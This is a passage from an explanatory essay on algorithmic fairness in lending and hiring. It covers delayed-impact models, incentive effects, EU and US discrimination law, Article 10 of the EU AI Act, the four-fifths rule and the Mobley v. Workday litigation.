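Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study what happens to people after the decision. In their model, a loan raises the borrower's credit score by *c*<sub>+</sub> if the borrower repays and lowers it by *c*<sub>−</sub> after a default. People who don't get a loan keep their old score. For someone who will repay with probability *p*, the expected change is:

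*pc*<sub>+</sub> − (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>−</sub>

Suppose that in the lending example a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default takes away 150. A loan to a high earner then adds 30 points on average, while a loan to a low earner takes away 105. The table shows the effect on each group's average score, which includes people who got no loan.

| Policy | Loans to B | Repaid loans, both groups | Change in A's average score | Change in B's average score |
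|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 200 | 480 | +20 | +10 |
| Equal opportunity, by refusing a quarter of A's high earners | 200 | 400 | +15 | +10 |
| Equalized odds | 273 | 436 | +16.4 | −2.7 |
| Statistical parity | 300 | 420 | +15 | −7.5 |

Under parity, B gets 100 more loans, but its members end up with lower scores on average than if the bank had lent to none of them. Liu and colleagues call this "active harm", and it begins once the bank lends to about 57 of B's low earners. They call it "relative harm" when a policy leaves the group worse off than the most profitable policy would. The single cutoff, though, widens the gap between the groups, because A's average score rises twice as much as B's.

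Loans to low earners would raise B's average score only if a repaid loan helped more than four times as much as a default hurt. In other populations, many refused applicants are just below the cutoff, and extra loans can help them. Liu and colleagues prove that both parity and equal opportunity can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Parity is more likely to do harm when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender loses less by changing how it treats the small group than how it treats the large one. In one of their simulations with American credit scores from 2003, parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers.

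Equal opportunity often increases lending to the disadvantaged group less than parity does, and it can even reduce that lending. This happens if the group gets fewer loans overall but its good borrowers are already easier to identify than the other group's.

Errors in the data strengthen the case for a correction. If a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it refuses people who would have benefited from a loan, so it could lend to more of the group before doing harm. For example, the bank that misjudges the late payers refuses 200 people whose scores would have risen by 30 points on average.

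Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender who wants to help a group should maximize the group's later scores directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the lending example, this would mean approving B's high earners and none of its low earners. The approach requires good estimates of how loans affect people, and a credit score is only part of a person's welfare. The results also do not carry over to every decision. Weerts and colleagues contrast loans with job interviews, which benefit all the candidates if all are qualified. An extra interview is much less likely to harm someone than an extra loan.

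### Whether fairness can pay for itself

A correction that costs the lender money now might earn it money later. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapt Liu and colleagues' model to show that a lender can gain by accepting people just below its cutoff if a first loan leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than a refusal would.

An applicant might have a 50% chance of repaying a loan from a bank that breaks even at 50%. The first loan costs the bank nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 60%, and the bank profits from lending to them again. If they default, the chance falls to 40%, and the bank refuses them. The bank therefore gains on average, although the applicant's average prospects are unchanged.

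The bank would gain just as much if a default cut the chance to 20%, but borrowers like this would then be worse off on average. Valdrighi and colleagues also point out that a lender that simply counts wrong predictions can benefit from defaults themselves, because people who have defaulted are easier to predict. Better results for the lender are therefore not evidence that borrowers have gained.

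Their proof is most favourable to a standard that helps the worse-off group without reducing approvals for anyone. If the lender equalizes the groups partly by refusing more people in the better-off group, the gains from one group have to exceed the losses from the other. In simulations with credit scores where the lender counted only the loans it made, policies that gave fairness little weight did worse than some fairer policy for both the lender and the disadvantaged group. But the researchers chose how much each repayment or default would change a score, so the simulations show the consequences of those choices, and the real effects still need to be measured.

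### How people respond to the rule

People may also change their behaviour in response to how an organization makes decisions. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), Patty and Penn compare research on fair algorithms with economists' older work on discrimination. Most of the research on fair algorithms takes people's qualifications as fixed, while some of the economists' work treats them as the result of choices, such as whether to pay for training.

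Suppose training costs $5,000 and a job is worth $20,000 to the worker. If training raises the chance of being hired from 20% to 60%, it is worth $8,000 on average, and people will pay for it. If an employer refuses to hire anyone from a certain group because it believes they are untrained, training is worth nothing to members of that group, and the cycle that Eidelson describes begins. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that two groups with identical abilities can diverge in this way. A perfectly accurate dataset would then support the employer's belief, even though that belief is the reason the group is untrained.

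A fairness rule could break this cycle by giving the group a reason to train. But if the employer meets a quota by hiring 60% of the group regardless of training, the reward for training disappears again. The incentive depends on how much the qualification raises a person's chance of being selected, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the lending example, this difference is 56 percentage points in both groups (89 − 33 and 67 − 11). The groups can therefore have equal incentives despite unequal error rates, provided that people who become reliable come to resemble the reliable members of their own group.

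Incentives can also justify ignoring accurate information. Patty and Penn describe a 2020 model of criminal sentencing by Jung and colleagues, in which a judge wants to minimize crime. People can choose whether to offend but not which group they belong to. Using group membership would improve the judge's predictions but weaken the connection between what people do and whether they go to prison. The rule that minimizes crime ignores group membership and gives both groups the same error rates. This argument for equalized odds doesn't depend on anyone's view of justice, though it assumes that the judge doesn't value accuracy for its own sake.

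Hiding information doesn't always help. Some American laws stop employers from asking early on whether an applicant has a criminal record. In Patty and Penn's model, such a law can benefit both employers and applicants or harm both. This may be one reason the laws have had mixed results.

### From the algorithm to the whole organization

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that much of this debate is about the wrong thing, because an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. He sees fairness as a property of the whole system of officials, rules and software that makes a decision, so nobody can assess it by examining the software alone.

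His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores in bail decisions. The change benefited white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient when they used the scores, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less. The gap did not arise because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races. A test of the scores' error rates would not have predicted the gap.

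Narayanan also criticizes hiring software whose vendors advertise that it has passed bias audits but do not let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, one video-interview tool gave the candidate a much higher score. A tool like this could treat every group equally and still fail to predict job performance.

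More recent field evidence concerns Meta, which changed how it delivers housing adverts to reduce differences between the groups that see them. In a 2025 study that Narayanan cites, Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system with real adverts. It reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

These cases show that a better fairness score doesn't guarantee a better outcome, but calling the connection between the two "nebulous" goes too far for some systems. If software refuses loans automatically, its approval rate is the share of applicants who get a loan. The connection is much weaker when a judge or caseworker can ignore the score. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can be useful for diagnosis but objects to treating them as targets. He would rather study the benefits and drawbacks of the whole process, including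 changes that don't involve the algorithm, such as recruiting more widely.

### Measurements that would settle the question

For the late payers, the bank could examine the full payment histories of just 100 of B's high earners and estimate their repayment rate with a standard error of four or five percentage points, which is enough to tell 60% from 80%. A bank that had refused such applicants in the past would first have to lend to a random sample of them. It could then compare the original and corrected policies on the true outcomes. If the correction still lost money, the trade-off would be real.

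Where people assign the labels, as in performance reviews, *Fairness On The Ground* adapts a method from psychology called signal detection theory. The method measures separately how well reviewers distinguish good work from bad and how readily they give good ratings. A difference between groups in the second measure suggests bias, but the method needs some cases with known correct labels. For developers without such cases, *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) proposes adding a known bias to data they trust and checking whether a correction removes it. This shows only whether the correction works for that kind of bias.

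The bank could find out whom the loans help by lending to a random selection of applicants near its cutoff, then tracking both the borrowers and the applicants it refused over several years. Comparing the two groups' later incomes, debts and credit scores would give measured effects to replace the assumed 75 and 150 points. If the borrowers did better, extra lending near the cutoff would be helping them, but if they did worse, a lower cutoff would harm the group it was supposed to benefit.

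Incentives are harder to study because people need time to learn about a rule and respond to it. A large bank could introduce the corrected policy at randomly chosen branches, then compare who applies and how applicants' finances change over the following years. The trial would also show whether loan officers follow the policy or override it, which can't be learned from analyzing the model's scores.

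## What the law requires beyond representative data

Courts and legislators have had to decide when people may act on accurate statistics about groups. Their answers vary by country, type of decision and, in the US, presidential administration.

### Accurate statistics that courts would not allow

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid its retired employees a monthly pension for life. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's to cover the difference. Nobody disputed the mortality figures, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) that the surcharge violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work.

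In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the department could not require women to make larger pension contributions than men because women live longer on average. Title VII protects "any individual", and many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home less pay throughout their careers and would get nothing in return. The Court said that "even a true generalization about the class" did not justify this. The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. The justices replied that group insurance always involves subsidies, such as from the healthy to the sick, and that only habit makes one seem less fair than another. They added that Title VII has no exception for employers who can show that one sex costs more to employ.

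The point about individuals is not a sufficient argument, because any insurer that uses a table charges some people for risks they don't personally have. Sex differs from diet or marriage because Congress made it a protected attribute. The court asked whether the treatment would have been different "but for that person's sex", so the ruling is closest to the view that group membership should have caused no difference. But the ruling covers only the direct effect of sex on treatment. An employer that treated men and women with the same record identically would pass, regardless of what had shaped their records.

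The department had about 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. If their salaries were similar and the fund needed the same total, a single rate would have raised men's contributions by about 2.5% and cut women's by about 11%. The court refused to order refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have thought such plans were lawful. It also let employers give everyone equal sums to buy pensions on the open market, where a woman might still get a smaller monthly payment. Later, in *Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) stopped employers from offering only pension plans that paid women less each month for the same contributions.

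European law went further on insurance. A 2004 directive required equal premiums for men and women. According to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the directive let countries exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor. The consumer group Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's exemption, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down the provision that allowed such exemptions. Its reasoning was narrower than in *Manhart*. The EU had adopted equal premiums as its goal, and an exemption with no end date could keep it from ever reaching that goal.

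Kokott (2010) had argued more broadly to the court, in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, that work, diet and smoking also affect how long people live and that insurers use sex partly because it is easier to record. She did not think the risk of higher premiums for some customers could justify discrimination.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) applied the ban to new contracts from 21 December 2012. Insurers may still use features that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. For example, a car insurer can charge more for powerful engines even though men drive more of them, but it can't use the driver's height or weight. This is the test of predictive power described earlier for women's colleges.

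Suppose young men cost a car insurer £1,200 a year and young women £800, and there are equal numbers of each. Charging everyone £1,000 raises women's premiums by 25% and cuts men's by 17%. If a quarter of the women then stop buying insurance, the price has to rise to about £1,029 to cover costs. Insurers can also look for other features that indicate the same risk. In a study of British car insurance, Stephen McDonald (2015) found signs that insurers had started to price young drivers partly by occupation, in a way that favoured jobs held mostly by women. The ban therefore had a more reliable effect on what insurers could ask about than on how much each group paid.

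### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include credit scoring, hiring and decisions about welfare benefits. The Act would cover the bank in the lending example. Its rules on data, in Article 10, require much more than representative data. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Paragraph 1 applies the article's standards to the data that developers use to train a model, choose between versions of it and test the final one. Paragraph 2 requires developers to keep track of their design choices, where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. They must also state their assumptions about what the data is "supposed to measure and represent", which is close to the demand that Jacobs and Wallach make about constructs. Finally, they must assess whether they have enough suitable data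 and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying.

Paragraph 2 also requires developers to examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Under the article, developers should take particular care when a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as they did in the simulated police patrols in Oakland.

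Paragraph 3 requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It doesn't specify whether "representative" means matching the population's proportions or including enough people from each group. But it also requires the data's statistical properties to suit the system's purpose and the groups concerned, so a developer could probably justify including extra records from a small minority. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, which would rule out training a self-driving car only in Pittsburgh for use across a continent.

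Paragraphs 2 and 3 set separate requirements, so data can meet one without meeting the other. The bank's 1,200 records are complete, accurate and match its applicants exactly, but the bank still has to consider whether using them could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't define bias or name a statistical measure of it, though one of its explanatory recitals mentions biases in historical data. Developers have to look to discrimination law for the standard.

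Checking for bias often requires information that privacy law restricts, such as people's ethnicity, health or religion. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act, replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Under Article 4a, developers of high-risk systems may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect the data, limit its reuse, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They can't let other parties access it, which may make independent audits harder.

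Article 4a also extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't require any of them to look for bias. The permission supports the view that fairness requires knowing people's groups, at least for detecting bias. Amsterdam, for example, couldn't have discovered which nationalities its model wrongly flagged if it had deleted nationality from every file.

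### Application dates and missing standards

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring. An independent guide to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The permission to use sensitive data took effect on 27 July 2026, so that developers could start checking for bias before they have to.

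Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A developer who follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, and the European standards bodies have been drafting standards on dataset quality and bias management. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in July 2026 that these standards were behind schedule and that this had made compliance harder than expected.

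Standards could specify how the bank should document its data or how many records it needs to test each group. They are less suited to deciding whether group B's low incomes should count against its members. A committee of engineers could choose equalized odds over calibration, but the reasons would be moral and legal.

### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) tried to connect these statistical measures to European law in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that predicted every recorded label correctly would always satisfy it. For example, if the bank knew exactly who would repay, it would satisfy equalized odds because it would make no mistakes in either group, and it would lend to 60% of A and 40% of B. Any injustice behind that difference would carry over into its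 lending. A perfect prediction can fail a "bias-transforming" measure, such as statistical parity, so someone who adopts such a measure has to decide which differences in the world are acceptable.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that hold groups back as well as treating people alike. Their argument centers on indirect discrimination, which occurs in EU law when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A decision-maker who relies on a bias-preserving fairness measure may reproduce such a disadvantage and then have to justify it. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people where the data reflects inequality, though they do not say that bias-preserving ones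 are illegal.

The distinction is useful because it shows that equal error rates and calibration, often presented as opposites, both use the recorded outcomes as the target. But the paper also favours a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups among people who are similar in some legitimate respect. The bank approves every high earner and no low earner in both groups, so there is no disparity among people with the same income. If the comparison ignores income, B gets half as many loans as A. A court therefore has to decide whether income is a legitimate basis for comparison, which was the original disagreement.

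Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, object more broadly to reducing the law to a procedure for choosing fairness measures. European judges consider the aim, the alternatives and the circumstances of each case, and no statistical threshold decides the outcome.

EU law also limits how far a decision-maker can transform outcomes. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that gave automatic preference to equally qualified women for jobs where they were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let an employer consider reasons for choosing a particular man. These cases suggest that EU law permits some departures from equal treatment but rarely requires them, and that separate cutoffs for each group would be risky. A bank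 could more safely look for a different criterion that predicts repayment and excludes fewer members of B.

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. They argue that some proxies are so closely tied to a protected attribute that using them is direct discrimination. The distinction matters because EU law allows few justifications for direct discrimination, and accurate prediction is usually not one of them.

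### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law has a similar idea, called disparate impact. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded many more Black than white applicants, and the company could not show that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled them unlawful even if the company had meant no harm.

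Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII in 1991. Workers must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

For the first step, US agencies have used a rule of thumb since 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. They wrote the rule for employment, but the lending example shows how it works.

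| Lending policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Perfect knowledge of who will repay | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| Equalized odds | 55% | 45% | 83% |
| Statistical parity | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Even a bank that knew exactly who would repay would fail the four-fifths test, so better predictions can't guarantee a pass. To pass while still making 600 loans, the bank would have to lend to 67 low earners from group B instead of 67 high earners from group A, and about 40 fewer borrowers would repay.

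The four-fifths rule is only a starting point for an investigation. If an employer hires six of ten male applicants and four of ten female applicants, the women's hiring rate is 67% of the men's. That fails the rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, hiring 50% of the men and 45% of the women gives a ratio of 90%, which passes. But that difference is almost certainly not due to chance, and an agency could still act on it.

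Disparate-impact analysis begins by comparing selection rates across groups, which resembles a check for statistical parity. If the rates are unequal, the employer can defend itself by showing that its test accurately measures what the job requires. The law doesn't require equal error rates at any stage.

The law also restricts the remedies. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race or sex, which rules out the correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven broke the law by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored highly enough. Employers have more freedom to design a fairer test before anyone takes it.

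### The federal retreat since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. According to the order, fear of such liability pushes employers to consider race to balance their workforces. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the result as a "fractured legal landscape".

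The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then closed its pending disparate-impact cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. But the order changed who enforces the law more than what it requires of employers, because a president can't repeal Title VII and workers can still sue under it.

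The order reflects the same suspicion of equalizing outcomes as the accuracy view, but it is stricter about the use of protected attributes. Corbett-Davies and Goel would let a decision-maker use such an attribute to improve predictions, while the administration's stated aim is to treat people without regard to it. They would disagree about a risk tool that must use a defendant's sex to be calibrated.

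A second order, issued in July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy and indicating uncertainty, and neutrality means that developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideology and criticizes models that changed the race or sex of historical figures. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write both requirements into their contracts.

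The order doesn't bind developers who sell only to private customers. Its standard works for pictures of historical people but is little help for pictures of imaginary chief executives, like those discussed earlier.

### State and city laws

State laws now differ on disparate impact, the basis for liability that the April order attacked. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. A Texas law that took effect on the same day bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Under these two statutes, a hiring model trained on accurate data could therefore be illegal in Chicago but legal in Dallas.

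Colorado passed a broader law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it. In a December 2025 order, the president singled out the law, arguing that it might force models to give false results to avoid differences between groups. A requirement for equal outcomes could do that if the groups really differ, but a requirement to examine and justify differences does not. A bank, for example, could leave applicants' scores unchanged and change how it lends.

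Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer therefore can't blame the software for a decision, but may still be able to argue that the decision was justified because the software measured the right qualifications.

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on disclosure. It requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's. The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers can keep using a tool even if its ratios are very low. Mills reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement weak.

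### The case against Workday

An important American test of these questions is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers that used the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose but allowed claims of disparate impact to continue.

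According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workers, which could reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this. If the plaintiffs are right, the data could accurately describe each employer's workforce and still be a poor guide to whom that employer should hire. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race.

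Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and that employers make the decisions. Several rulings in 2026 have nevertheless gone against it. According to HR Dive, Lin found that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters in the state. Workday could be directly liable for what it did on employers' behalf, whether or not the employers were liable.

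Lin also allowed a claim that the tools use proxies for disability. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, gives the example of gaps in employment history. Such gaps might help predict how long a person will stay in a job, so a court could eventually have to decide in this case whether accurate prediction justifies using them.

The case is still far from that point. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally let people over 40 join a collective claim, because they share the question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them. More than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring claims about race, sex, age and disability on behalf of much larger groups. Workday opposed that request in November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age claim, according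 to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that they report the same rejections and silence from employers that had switched on the AI features as from those that had not. That comparison is weak evidence either way, because most applicants would report rejections whether the tools were biased, fair or switched off. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received 356 million applications in 2024 and made 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications.

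A proper test would compare similar applicants' selection rates by age, with and without the tools. But according to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages and that their expert did not analyse age. Workday has results from its own bias tests, but Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 1 June that a judge had held that attorney-client privilege protects them. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove a disparity without the most obvious evidence for or against it.

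### Accurate prediction as a legal defence

A decision-maker asked to justify unequal outcomes might argue that its predictions were accurate. In 2020 the US housing department issued fair-housing rules that included a defence for some predictive models. A federal judge suspended the rules before they took effect, and the department withdrew them in 2023.

The case for such a defence is strong when a bad prediction harms the person it is about. If the bank lent to more of B's low earners to reach the four-fifths ratio, about four in five of the extra borrowers would default. A bank that feared a lawsuit could also reach the ratio by refusing loans to people in A, which helps nobody. Even a bank that predicted every repayment correctly would fail the four-fifths test in this example. To pass without a defence, it would have to lend to some people who would default or refuse some who would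 repay, however the difference between the groups arose.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, 2016) gives the main reason for caution about accepting accurate prediction as a defence. Developers train a model to predict its label, so they can nearly always show that it does. If that were enough, disparate-impact law would have little effect on machine learning. The developers of the health-care cost tool would have had an excellent defence, because the fault was in the tool's label, not in its predictions. A bank that counted late payers as defaulters could likewise have cited perfectly calibrated scores.

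Under *Manhart*, an employer can't use sex itself, however well it predicts costs, so it seems odd to allow a proxy that predicts only because it reveals sex. But a defence based on accuracy alone treats that proxy the same way as income, which predicts repayment equally well within each group.

The better rule accepts accuracy as part of a defence. The decision-maker would also have to show that it predicted the right thing, checked the label against other evidence and looked for less discriminatory alternatives. The bank's income model would easily pass the first two tests. It might fail the third if rent payment history would identify more of the 80 reliable low earners in B.

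This is roughly what the second and third steps of disparate-impact law already require, and the European test of necessity is similar. Neither test specifies how much a decision-maker must give up for a smaller disparity, so two reasonable judges could agree on every figure and still decide a case differently. If rent histories cost the bank nothing, it has no good reason to refuse them. If they cost it 5% of its profit, an American judge would ask whether the alternative still met the bank's legitimate needs, and a European judge would ask whether the disadvantage to B was proportionate.
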